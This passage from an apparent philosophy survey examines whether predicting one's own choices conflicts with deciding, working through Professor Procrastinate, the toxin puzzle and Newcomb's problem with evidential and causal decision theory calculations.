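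How much the adoption case counts against Levi depends on how certain the woman is. In everyday speech, people call themselves certain when their credence is about 0.99. The weak crowding-out thesis excludes only credences of 0 and 1, so the woman is not a counterexample if her credence that she will adopt is 0.99. If it is exactly 1, EDT cannot assign a value to not adopting, because her credences conditional on not adopting are undefined. This is a real difficulty for explaining how she could evaluate that option, but she is still able to choose it, because she would do so if she cared about different things.

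So the confusion claim is right about one argument, "I am certain to do it, so there is nothing for me to decide." Its conclusion about what is up to the agent rests directly on her credence that she will take the option, and the argument fails once she distinguishes the two.

### The two-standpoints view

Hieronymi's main target is the view that deciding and predicting belong to separate standpoints. She traces it to Kant, who tried to reconcile freedom with science by arguing that scientific methods cannot reveal the activity of a rational will. Later philosophers have mostly dropped his metaphysics but kept the idea that a person who deliberates must act "under the idea of freedom". Soteriou's *Determining the Future* explores how this idea relates to our sense that the future is open. Hieronymi finds two further claims in the standpoints view. One is that a person who is deciding may,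 or even must, ignore predictions about what she will do. The other is that she cannot properly decide about something while regarding it as certain, unless she changes her point of view.

The best argument for separate standpoints is that no amount of evidence adds up to a decision. Hieronymi accepts this, and she adapted the neuroscientist example that illustrates it from one that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard described to her. A person who merely predicts what he will do also seems evasive. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that it would be better to save it, but says he is only telling you what to expect, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. In 1958 Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart wrote that if a man claims to predict his own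 future actions with certainty from past experience, he implies that those actions will be to some degree involuntary.

The main objection is that people with ordinary faults need to predict their own behavior. In another of White's examples, you want to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. Nothing would stop you from being kind, but it still seems better to send an email. If you had to ignore the prediction to see yourself as free, you would make the call and hurt her.

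You use your prediction about the conversation as a reason for your decision about the email, so you need to have both in view. This is a problem for a defender who says that you switch standpoints, predicting from one and deciding from the other. Hieronymi can also explain the gambler's mistake without appealing to standpoints: he pretends that the prediction settles what will happen to the money, even though he will have to decide to place every bet. This is one of the two kinds of self-deception that she takes Jean-Paul Sartre to have meant by *bad faith*. The other is to treat a decision as if it settled the future by itself, like a gambler who resolves to stop and then acts as though he doesn't have to maintain that resolution.

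White thinks the standpoints view is right about a narrower class of predictions. Suppose you are wondering whether to get out of bed, and you think you will probably stay there. If you took this as a reason to get up and were persuaded, you would no longer be likely to stay in bed, and your reason would disappear. Nor would it be sensible to treat the prediction as a reason to stay, because you are free to overturn it. White therefore agrees with Spohn and Levi that P(A) has no bearing on whether to choose A. He points out that this is no objection to predicting how you will behave on the phone, since you have not yet decided to call.

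### Deciding as a belief that makes itself true

David Velleman treats a decision as a special kind of prediction, whereas the standpoints view separates the two. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates Velleman's account with Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. Velleman thinks she also has a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it, which gives her a motive to do what she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this extra motive may be enough to make her stay up, and the same goes for going to bed. Either belief would make itself true, and she decides by forming one of them while knowing that it works this way.

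On this account Tamsin has what Velleman calls *epistemic freedom*. She can form either of two incompatible beliefs without risk of error, even if she already has excellent evidence about what she will do. Velleman adapts an example from Anscombe in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient. Since the nurse will follow the doctor's instructions, the doctor would be right whatever he said, within reason, even if the evidence as a whole proved that the patient was going to the operating theatre. Velleman thinks we mistake this licence to believe different things for a power to make the future turn out in different ways.

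Joyce and Jenann Ismael have developed a variant that identifies a decision with a belief about that same decision, so Tamsin decides to go to bed by coming to believe that she decides to do so. The belief doesn't have to cause anything to happen in order to be true, just as saying "I promise" is itself making a promise. Joyce concludes that Tamsin's earlier evidence never constrains her. He therefore regards option-credences as harmless, and even thinks that beliefs about one's own decisions are needed to explain how deliberation leads to action.

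These accounts are attractive because they explain two puzzling things with ordinary beliefs. People usually know what they are about to do without observing themselves, as one would expect if deciding were a way of forming a justified belief. People also feel free, and the accounts explain this feeling without assuming any mysterious power of the will.

Fernandes's main objection is that Tamsin's belief that she will stay up is at most justified after she has formed it. Once she believes it, she has evidence that she will stay up, because she knows that the belief tends to make itself true. Before then, she knows only that either belief would be true if she formed it, which gives her no evidence that she will stay up rather than go to bed. Fernandes concludes that Velleman and Joyce must be relying on an unexplained ability to believe things at will. She also argues that their accounts would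 give people epistemic freedom over ordinary beliefs that they form in response to evidence.

The objection about justification seems right, and the doctor illustrates it. He can safely predict either destination, but he names one because the patient needs to be there. That need is a reason for acting, not evidence about where the patient will go. Velleman's account therefore still needs Hieronymi's distinction between the two kinds of reason, although every decision may bring a belief with it.

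Fernandes prefers to explain the feeling of freedom by ignorance, building on work by Levi and Tomis Kapitan. On this approach, Tamsin feels free partly because her evidence leaves open what she will decide. Fernandes thinks Tamsin can have option-credences as long as she regards each option as a serious possibility. The woman who trusts her friend about the adoption is a counterexample if she has ruled out refusing, but not if she is merely very confident that she won't refuse.

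### Professor Procrastinate

In all these cases people either expect to do what they have good reason to do or have no settled view. Cases in which someone expects to choose badly are harder. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, whom Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and who closely resembles Hedden's professor with the unwritten article. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks her to review a paper before presenting it at a job interview. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she accepts and does not write the review, the student will get no offer. She is able to write it, but if she accepts, she will freely put it off until it is too late.

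*Actualists* say that she ought to decline, because declining would actually turn out better than accepting. *Possibilists* say that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action she could carry out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, both sides can agree about everything she is able to do, including writing the review, and still disagree about which of those things count as relevant options.

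"Accept and write" is open to Procrastinate in the sense that she can accept today and, if she does, will be able to write next month. But perhaps no intention she could form today would lead her to write then. Smith came to think it pointless to assess a course of action that the agent cannot put into effect by wanting to now. This fits well with Hedden's view that options are present decisions. Procrastinate can decide today to accept or to decline, but she cannot make next month's decisions in advance.

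Suppose the first-rate offer is worth 10, the second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0. If Procrastinate is 10 per cent confident that she would write the review after accepting, the expected value of accepting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so she should decline. She should accept only if her confidence is above 60 per cent. The result depends on her credence that she will write the review, given that she accepts. Her credence that she will accept does not affect it, whether that credence is 0.05 or 0.95.

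Possibilists face the objection that their advice can be disastrous. Even if getting no offer would drive the student to suicide, possibilism implies that Procrastinate is obliged to accept, although she would then not write the review. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists answer that it can be right to give false advice. Fred Feldman imagines a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but this does not show that he ought to turn left. Possibilists can add that Procrastinate has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she will not write the review.

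Actualists seem to excuse Procrastinate too easily, since she escapes an obligation by being the kind of person who would not fulfil it. The simplest version of actualism also gives her two obligations that she cannot both fulfil. She ought to decline, because declining leads to a better outcome than accepting. But she also ought to accept and write, because doing both would be better than declining. Other versions avoid this result.

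Actualists have the better answer about what Procrastinate should do today. This is easiest to see when nobody else is involved. Christopher Woodard describes a nervous flyer who would be best off buying a plane ticket and boarding, but who would not board if she bought one. It is hard to believe that she should waste her money on the ticket. Possibilists better explain why declining does not free Procrastinate from blame. Timmerman's hybrid view combines parts of both. It includes a practical "ought" that takes a person's failings into account, and in this sense she sometimes ought to do something wrong now to stop herself doing something worse later.

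Hieronymi describes Procrastinate's trouble as a conflict between her reasons. Her evidence suggests that she won't write the review, while her reasons for acting favor writing it, and only one of these can happen. The best remedy would be to change the evidence, for example by making a side bet that would give her a stronger incentive to write. If she can't do that, she should decline. Either way, she is planning around her own later decision as if someone else were going to make it. Hieronymi considers this an ordinary form of weakness of will, and doesn't think its predictability makes it more puzzling.

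The confusion claim therefore fails for Procrastinate. She and the philosophers who disagree about her all know that she could write the review. The puzzle remains even when they distinguish between her ability, her option-credence and her conditional credence.

### How far a person may rely on her own faults

White argues that a person can't always use her faults as a reason for taking the next best course, even if Procrastinate may decline because of what she expects of herself. White's example is Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend has just told him something embarrassing. Pierre reasons that he will almost certainly give the secret away eventually, so he may as well tell it now, while it will impress the popular crowd. In terms of outcomes he has a point, because although it would be best to keep the secret for good, telling it now for some benefit is better than telling it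 later for none.

White objects that Pierre is profiting from his own disloyalty. His wish to impress people was never a good enough reason to betray his friend, and it does not become one just because he expects to betray her anyway. White therefore proposes an *anti-opportunism constraint*. Someone who expects to fail at the best course of action may choose the second best only for reasons that do not also favour it over the best. Impressing the crowd favours telling now over telling later, but it also favours telling now over keeping quiet, so Pierre may not use it as a reason. You may use your mother's feelings as a reason to send an email, because they favour the email over a cruel call but not over a kind one.

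The constraint can rule out unselfish acts too. White thinks that Pierre would still do wrong if he told the secret to cheer someone up. But Pierre may reveal it now to limit the damage if he expects that he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend much more harm. Hieronymi agrees about both versions of Pierre, though she puts the constraint a little differently. She thinks the reasoning that leads someone to a next best plan should respect the values they would act on if they could count on themselves.

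Someone who cares only about expected value will find the constraint hard to accept. White grants that it would be better overall for Pierre to tell now and gain something than to tell later and gain nothing, yet his constraint forbids Pierre to tell now for that reason. White also describes Patty, a smoker trying to quit, who keeps a nearly full pack because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. The constraint permits this, since saving money is compatible with quitting for good, and White is unsure whether to add a rule against it. Expected value alone may explain Patty's error, because keeping the cigarettes makes a relapse more likely, and a small increase in her risk of failing to quit could easily outweigh $10.

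Pierre's mistake is to treat his prediction that he won't keep a secret as permission not to keep it. He might say "I can't keep a secret", which confuses predicting that he won't with being unable to. But he could reason the same way by saying "I won't", without any confusion about his abilities.

### Resolving against the evidence

Marušić thinks that relying on such predictions is often a mistake in itself. He is concerned with promises and resolutions to do difficult things, such as the would-be marathon runner's resolution, made after breaking most of his exercise resolutions. In *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić (2015) argues that if something is important to us, we can rationally believe that we will do it, even against the evidence. This differs from believing something because it is comforting. In the lecture slides *Theoretical philosophy*, Gava stresses that on Marušić's view the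 truth of the belief still matters, because we mean to make it true by acting. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić contrasts promising the difficult with promising the impossible, which is not up to us at all.

Marušić calls it *epistemic evasion* to settle what you will do by looking at the evidence when it is up to you to decide. If you predict that you will be cruel on the phone, he would say, you are treating your words as if they were not up to you. This is very close to the confusion claim, since he accuses people who predict their own choices of mistaking what they are likely to do for something outside their control.

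White replies that the accusation overlooks the difference between now and later. When you decide not to call your mother, you do assume that you can't settle today how you will speak to her, because you expect to abandon any resolution you make. You can still accept that you will choose your words on the phone and be responsible for them. Marušić is right that something is wrong if you can't rely on your own resolutions, but White argues that the fault lies in your agency, not in your noticing it.

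Marušić also argues that people who defer to the evidence will undervalue their reasons for acting, because they will count a reason only to the extent that it makes success likely. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he goes in, he will probably walk out without confessing. If, for illustration, confessing is worth 100, going in without confessing is worth −1 and staying outside is worth 0, then even with a 5 per cent chance of confessing, the expected value of going in is 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 4.05. Green should therefore go in, and he can fully accept the evidence about himself while still giving the moral importance of confessing its proper weight.

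White seems right that relying on evidence about oneself need not be evasive. This does not fully solve Marušić's problem, because Green only has to walk through a door, whereas a person who makes a promise has to commit himself to a whole course of action. Promising also involves someone else, whom the promiser risks misleading if he promises against the evidence, as Marušić notes in *Belief and Difficult Action*. Hieronymi thinks that evidence of weakness can both show how difficult a plan will be and support a prediction of failure. She concedes that she may therefore still need to answer Marušić.

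### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes an intention that seems impossible to form even though the act would be easy. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

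You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill, so you expect not to drink it. Planning to intend it tonight and change your mind in the morning won't work, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids giving yourself an excellent reason to drink, such as by hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't.

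Kavka concludes that we cannot intend whatever we want to, any more than we can believe whatever we want to. Intentions depend on reasons for the act, and the million dollars is a reason only for having the intention. White explains that many philosophers also think it is irrational to intend something while believing that you may well not do it. On that view, you need to expect to drink the toxin in order to intend it rationally, and you can't just choose to expect it. Velleman's account gives the same result. If you told yourself tonight that you were going to drink the toxin, you would have no reason to think that believing this would lead you to do it, because you know that tomorrow you won't want to.

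In the toxin puzzle, what you expect to do tomorrow limits what you can decide tonight. The difficulty doesn't come from an expectation about tonight's decision, or from a belief that you can't drink the toxin. You know you could pick up the vial and swallow it, but remembering this doesn't make the intention to drink it any easier to form.

Late in Kavka's story, you remember Newcomb's problem and look for evidence that earlier recipients of the offer won the million if and only if they drank the toxin. You learn that no one has received the offer before. If earlier recipients had shown this pattern, drinking the toxin in the afternoon would have been evidence that the money had reached your account that morning, even though drinking it could not have put the money there.

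## Newcomb's problem: two boxes and a predictor

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, the money has either arrived or not by the time you decide whether to drink. Newcomb's problem has the same timing, but the reward depends on a prediction of your act rather than on your intention. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969.

A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (*one-boxing*) or take both (*two-boxing*), and she keeps the contents. A predictor has already examined her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if he forecast two-boxing. She doesn't know his forecast, but she knows that he predicts correctly for 90 per cent of the people who take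 one box and 90 per cent of those who take both.

The argument for one-boxing starts from how players fare. Nine out of ten one-boxers find the million, and nine out of ten two-boxers find an empty box. Under EDT, the options are worth

one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

Two-boxers argue that nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind and who, whatever is in it, will hope that the player takes both. CDT also recommends two-boxing.

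The boxes can make one-boxing look more effective than it is. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes Joyce's version, which has no boxes. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He says that on Friday he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. The problem has the same structure, but it is harder to see what refusing would achieve.

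Nozick found that people split almost evenly between taking one box and taking both, and that many on each side thought the other side was being silly. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent favoured two-boxing and 31 per cent one-boxing. One-boxers ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers reply that every one-boxer could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

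### Changing the probability of one-boxing

Let p be the player's option-credence in one-boxing. The million is in the box if she one-boxes and the predictor is right, or if she two-boxes and he is wrong. Her credence that it is there is therefore

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

CDT uses this figure, because the contents of the box are outside her influence. EDT uses the conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Three values of p give these results:

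| p | Credence that the million is there | CDT: one box | CDT: both boxes | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | $180,000 | $181,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | $820,000 | $821,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The CDT values vary greatly with p, but two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. If m is her credence that the million is there, one-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000, which equals m × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The m terms cancel when we subtract, so the difference does not depend on p.

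The EDT values do not change. Her credence that she will one-box and find the million is 0.9p, and dividing it by p gives 0.9. Her credence that she will two-box and find the million is 0.1(1 − p), and dividing it by 1 − p gives 0.1. The probability of her choice cancels out as long as p is neither 0 nor 1, since either value would leave one of the ratios undefined.

Her option-credence does tell her how much she should expect to win. At p = 0.1 the average is 0.1 × $900,000 + 0.9 × $101,000 = $180,900, and at p = 0.9 it is $820,100. So a player who thinks she will probably take both boxes should lower her hopes. As long as the conditional credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1, neither rule gives her different advice. (The next section asks whether they would stay there if she noticed her own inclination.)

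Suppose two players agree about everything so far. Each is sure that she can take one box and that she can take both, has an option-credence of 0.5, and accepts the figures of 0.9 and 0.1. One follows EDT and takes only the opaque box, while the other follows CDT and takes both. Neither has mistaken a likelihood for an ability. They disagree about whether acausal reasoning is a mistake, so the confusion claim cannot explain the whole dispute.

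### A million out of reach

However, the confusion turns up in arguments about Newcomb's problem. A player might think, "I will probably two-box, so the million is out of my reach." If she means that she is unable to take just the opaque box, she has made the mistake that the confusion claim describes. With p at 0.1, she is unlikely to one-box, but she can still do it by leaving the transparent box where it is.

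She might mean instead that the million is probably not there. That is correct, since her credence that it is there is only 0.18. But whether she gets it depends only on whether it is there, not on which option she takes. David Lewis, a leading two-boxer, wrote that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had already settled the matter. This reason applies equally to a player who was 99 per cent likely to one-box. So the careless player may reach a conclusion that Lewis would accept, but Lewis's argument for it does not use p.

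With a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, one two-boxer in ten wins the largest prize, $1,001,000. So one-boxers would be making a similar mistake if they said that nobody can win it because the predictor would have foreseen the choice to take both boxes.

In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie made a more serious charge, that no conceivable situation fits everything people naturally take the problem to involve. He went through the ways a predictor might succeed. If a hidden trapdoor removes the million when the player reaches for the second box, she should take only one box, because taking both would lose her the million. If the predictor is a hypnotist who makes people choose as he predicted, she would do better to take both boxes, but she may not be free to. If the predictor reads her character infallibly, Mackie thought it pointless to ask what she should do, since her character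 has already determined what she will do. As Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Mackie softened this judgement for cases where character does not rigidly determine the choice.

A hypnotist who would override any contrary wish is like Frankfurt's demon, but a psychologist who reads the player's character is not. The psychologist might foresee that she will come across the argument for two-boxing, think it over and find it convincing. The argument is then part of the reason why she takes both boxes, so giving it to her was not idle. Advice would be idle for someone whose choice no argument could alter, but a predictable person can still be open to argument. Mackie's charge therefore rests on treating a predictable choice as if it were no choice, which is a mistake even if the predictor is perfect, as Hieronymi's adoption case illustrates.

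Pollock made a similar move in 2010. He thought two-boxing was the right choice, but he had to explain how a predictor could succeed with people who deliberate rationally. He suggested that some property of these people might force them to take one box, so that their choices would only seem voluntary. Neal objects that such choices would be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property. Neal is right, because whether people are free when their choices have causes doesn't depend on whether anyone forecasts those choices, and players in Newcomb's problem are as free as someone choosing lunch.

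### What it means to be 90 per cent accurate

Levi objected in 1975 that describing the predictor as highly accurate does not fully specify the problem. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 players take both boxes. A predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Nobody finds the million, and EDT recommends two-boxing, since $1,000 is better than nothing. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalls that when he first heard the problem, he thought the predictor must work like this, because he was sure almost everyone would take both boxes.

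It is also not enough to say that 90 per cent of the predictor's forecasts of each kind come true. This gives the probability of a choice given a forecast, whereas EDT needs the probability of a forecast given a choice. If the player thinks the two forecasts equally likely, the figures happen to coincide and EDT favours one-boxing as before. But suppose she thinks there is only one chance in 10,000 that he forecast one-boxing. Her credence that the million is there, given that she one-boxes, is then

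(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9999) = 0.0009, approximately.

One-boxing is worth about $899 under EDT and two-boxing about $1,011, so EDT now recommends two-boxing.

Her option-credence has also changed, from 0.5 when she thought the forecasts equally likely to just over 0.1 now. In this version of the problem, then, EDT's recommendation can change along with p. Because the conditional credences have changed as well, this is no sign that she is confused about what she is able to do. But it does mean that p cancels out only if the problem fixes the predictor's accuracy separately for one-boxers and two-boxers.

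Neal thinks this is the natural way to read the problem, and it answers Levi's objection. He also shows that the problem needs a second condition, because a predictor's record with other people may be a poor guide to his accuracy about the player. In Neal's version, nothing the player knows while she deliberates may rationally change her credence that the forecast is correct, given the act she chooses. She may know that she lives in Paris, has a headache and has just remembered Nozick's argument for two-boxing, but given that she one-boxes, her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing must still be 0.9.

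This condition is easy to break by accident. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) describes a game show whose predictor, Cassandra, is right 99 per cent of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. The next contestant, who says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, takes both boxes and wins $1,000. Neal points out that she could have worked out beforehand that the opaque box was empty, since she knew that philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra had asked about nothing else. One-boxing would have left her with nothing, so she should take both boxes even under EDT, although the story makes her look foolish for doing so.

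Neal's example of players who choose at random shows that an option-credence can itself violate the condition. Suppose half of all players use a device that makes them one-box with probability 0.8, and the other half use one that makes them one-box with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell which device each player uses but cannot foresee its result, so he predicts that everyone in the first group will one-box and everyone in the second will two-box. His predictions are correct for 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers.

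A player in the first group can work out that the million is in the box. The forecast is therefore certainly right if she one-boxes and certainly wrong if she two-boxes. Its average accuracy, weighted by the 0.8 and 0.2 probabilities of these acts, is still 0.8, but that figure no longer applies to each act separately. Under both rules, she should now ignore the device and take both boxes. She can infer what is in the box from her option-credence without confusion, because the predictor responded to the probability and not to the act. Nozick excluded the case by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if he foresees that a player will choose at random. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated, though he thinks that a player in the standard problem has no reason to randomise anyway.

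### A predictor who could exist

Neal argues that Newcomb's problem could be staged in real life, though many philosophers regard it as science fiction. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent, and he thinks an unscrupulous organisation with enough money could achieve this with ordinary statistics. It would sort people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are. Asking people what they would choose would be unreliable, so to find out how often each category takes one box, it would have a sample of people play what they believed was a real game, with false evidence that the predictor was accurate. Once it had good figures, it could run genuine games and tell later players the truth about its accuracy.

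In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a first category, in which 5 per cent would one-box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a second, in which 55 per cent would. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. He can bring both rates to about 77 per cent by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9 per cent of the first. Under EDT, one-boxing is then worth $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

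A player who doesn't know which category she belongs to should accept the 77 per cent figure for herself. If she has no other relevant information, her option-credence in one-boxing should match the share of one-boxers in the whole population, which is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.15. Her credence that she will one-box and that the predictor forecast it is about 0.1155. Her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, given that she one-boxes, is therefore 0.1155 / 0.15 = 0.77. This is a legitimate use for an option-credence, although Spohn and Levi say option-credences are useless. But if she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice.

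Neal admits that private knowledge is the greatest threat to his condition. A player might think of an argument for two-boxing so unusual that she doubts whether a prediction based on statistics about people like her could have accounted for it. He shows that this extra knowledge need not change her estimate if she has no reason to think her own characteristics make her more or less predictable than anyone else. Whether a real player could be in this position is an empirical question. Neal's argument requires only that we can imagine such a game without demons or future technology, and he seems to have established that we can.

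He argues that players should take both boxes. He illustrates this with an *impersonal* version in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. The predictor puts $1 million in every player's opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and in nobody's if most would two-box. Suppose the players are adults in Toronto, who know that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of them would one-box and think the two equally likely. A typical Torontonian who one-boxes should then be 80 per cent confident that the majority would do the same, so EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But if one player gets the million, they all do, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

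A follower of EDT can answer by comparing people across cities. Suppose many cities play, and 80 per cent of people would one-box in half of them and 20 per cent in the other half. Across all the cities, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in cities where everyone gets the million. Within each city, though, two-boxers get $1,000 more. That comparison seems the right one for a person who is choosing, since she can't move to a luckier city by giving up $1,000. This is a strong argument for two-boxing, and it does not depend on whether she is likely to two-box or free to one-box.

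Extending the argument to individual forecasts takes another step. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and a player has no idea what connects her choice with his forecast. But Neal thinks that she would take both boxes if she knew the details, whatever those details were, and so she should take both without knowing them.

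Pollock had argued in the same way about a gene that inclines people to one choice or the other. If a player took a test to learn which variant she had, she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both without the test. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that she faces a different problem before and after the test, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only beforehand. Anyone who assumes that this difference doesn't matter is already assuming that EDT is false. Ahmed is right that she can change her choice without contradiction. His position is still uncomfortable, because the player can see before the test that she would two-box whatever the result.

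Some one-boxers may be responding to uncertainty. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of the problem with small prizes. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choices, and that 92 per cent of one-boxers had found the larger prize, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. No such program existed. Sixty-five per cent of the participants chose one box. Shafir and Tversky suggest that when people don't know how something has turned out, they may act as if they could still influence it, even though they don't believe they can. They call this "quasi-magical thinking". If they are right, these one-boxers are confused about causes, not about which options are open. Neal doubts that the experiment was a proper Newcomb problem, partly because the stakes were about a dollar and the participants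 had little reason to think hard.

### A predictor who simulates the player

Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about predictors who are almost never wrong. He thinks that to be, say, 99.99 per cent accurate, a predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts in detail, since her choice might depend on whether a certain memory came back to her or her pencil broke. He also assumes that a good enough simulation of a person would be conscious. If so, a player deciding what to do can't tell whether she is real or simulated.

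This changes what her choice can cause. If she is the real player, one-boxing loses $1,000. If she is the simulation, one-boxing makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Suppose that she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and that, even if she is the simulation, she wants the real player to do well. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

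EDT and CDT both recommend one-boxing here. CDT does so as long as the chooser's credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. That credence is about who she is, and it can stay the same however likely she is to one-box. Neal finds that she might do best to choose at random if the predictor ran several unreliable simulations.

The calculation is sound, but it may no longer be about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, the player knows that the predictor filled the boxes before she began to deliberate, and a player who might be a simulation does not know this. Neal acknowledges the point and says that anyone who insists on that condition should conclude that a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. This depends on his conjecture that only a simulation could be so accurate. If we stipulate a predictor who is right 99.99 per cent of the time by some other method,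 CDT still recommends two-boxing and EDT still recommends one-boxing.

### A decision that begins before the prediction

Spohn defends one-boxing without relying on simulations or on EDT, as do Viger and colleagues. Both say that two-boxers are wrong about when the decision is made. As Viger and colleagues report, Spohn argued in 2012 that a player has in effect already decided by the time the predictor examines her. On his view, being rational commits a player to one-boxing, and the predictor can observe that she is rational. Her decision is then a common cause of the forecast and of her later act. Spohn conceded that it sounds strange to say that someone has decided a question she has never considered, but he thought this was his account's only weakness. Neal considers it a serious one, because people can reconsider long-held views and change their minds.

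Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as a process that takes time, like a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the shot. Yet a golfer who plans to stop at the moment of impact will hit the ball badly, because nobody can perform the first half of a good swing without the second. Similarly, they say, a player can reliably get the million only if she is disposed to take one box and follows through. Rationality connects the stages of this process, since a rational person's decisions have to cohere with the rest of her psychology.

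They accept that two-boxing would be right for someone outside this process. If a friend whom Cassandra had never interviewed took the sick player's place, the friend should take both boxes and hope the player was a firm one-boxer. They object that the standard argument for two-boxing treats the player like the friend.

Viger and colleagues also reject the two-boxer's claim that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. Lewis evaluated such claims by holding the past fixed and imagining a small departure from the laws of nature just before the choice. Viger and colleagues think this makes the player act out of character and the predictor get it wrong, which contradicts the set-up. They prefer a *backtracking* conditional, which lets the past vary with the choice. If she had taken both boxes, she would have been a different sort of person, Cassandra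 would have noticed, and the opaque box would have been empty.

Both ways of speaking are legitimate, as several philosophers on each side have said, but the question is which one should guide a choice. The golf analogy is useful for someone who has not yet met the predictor. It is less helpful to a player standing in front of the boxes, since Viger and colleagues agree that she can no longer influence the predictor and that her choice only reveals her nature. If a golfer with a sore shoulder found that she could relax after hitting a perfect shot, she would have every reason to do so. Viger and colleagues answer that Cassandra nearly always foresees such changes of heart. That is true, but it only concerns what is probably in the box given each choice, which two-boxers already accept.

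Another problem with the appeal to coherence is that two-boxing coheres very well with a lifelong two-boxer's psychology. If she one-boxed on a whim, she would be acting out of character, like the one-boxer in Lewis's imagined departure from the laws of nature. Coherence alone therefore cannot be a reason for both players to take one box. Viger and colleagues need the additional claim that a rational person would have been a one-boxer from the start, which two-boxers deny. They also say that a player's choice depends on her past and that she is free to make it. These claims can both be true, because a disposition to choose one way is not an inability to choose the other.

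### Choosing an act or a way of choosing

Greene thinks the two sides are imagining different experiments. If we vary a player's act and hold the forecast fixed, two-boxing makes her $1,000 richer. If we vary the decision theory she uses and let the predictor respond, she tends to end up with $1 million when her theory recommends one-boxing. Both results concern causes, so someone can favour one-boxing without accepting that an act is better merely because it is a sign of good fortune.

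Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, models this with the equations that statisticians use to separate causes from correlations. In his model, the player's act has no effect on the forecast, since the forecast comes first, but the decision theory she follows can affect both. For example, someone who follows CDT might move her eyes differently from someone who follows EDT, and the predictor might notice. Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should impose on everyone, perhaps through education, to maximize average winnings.

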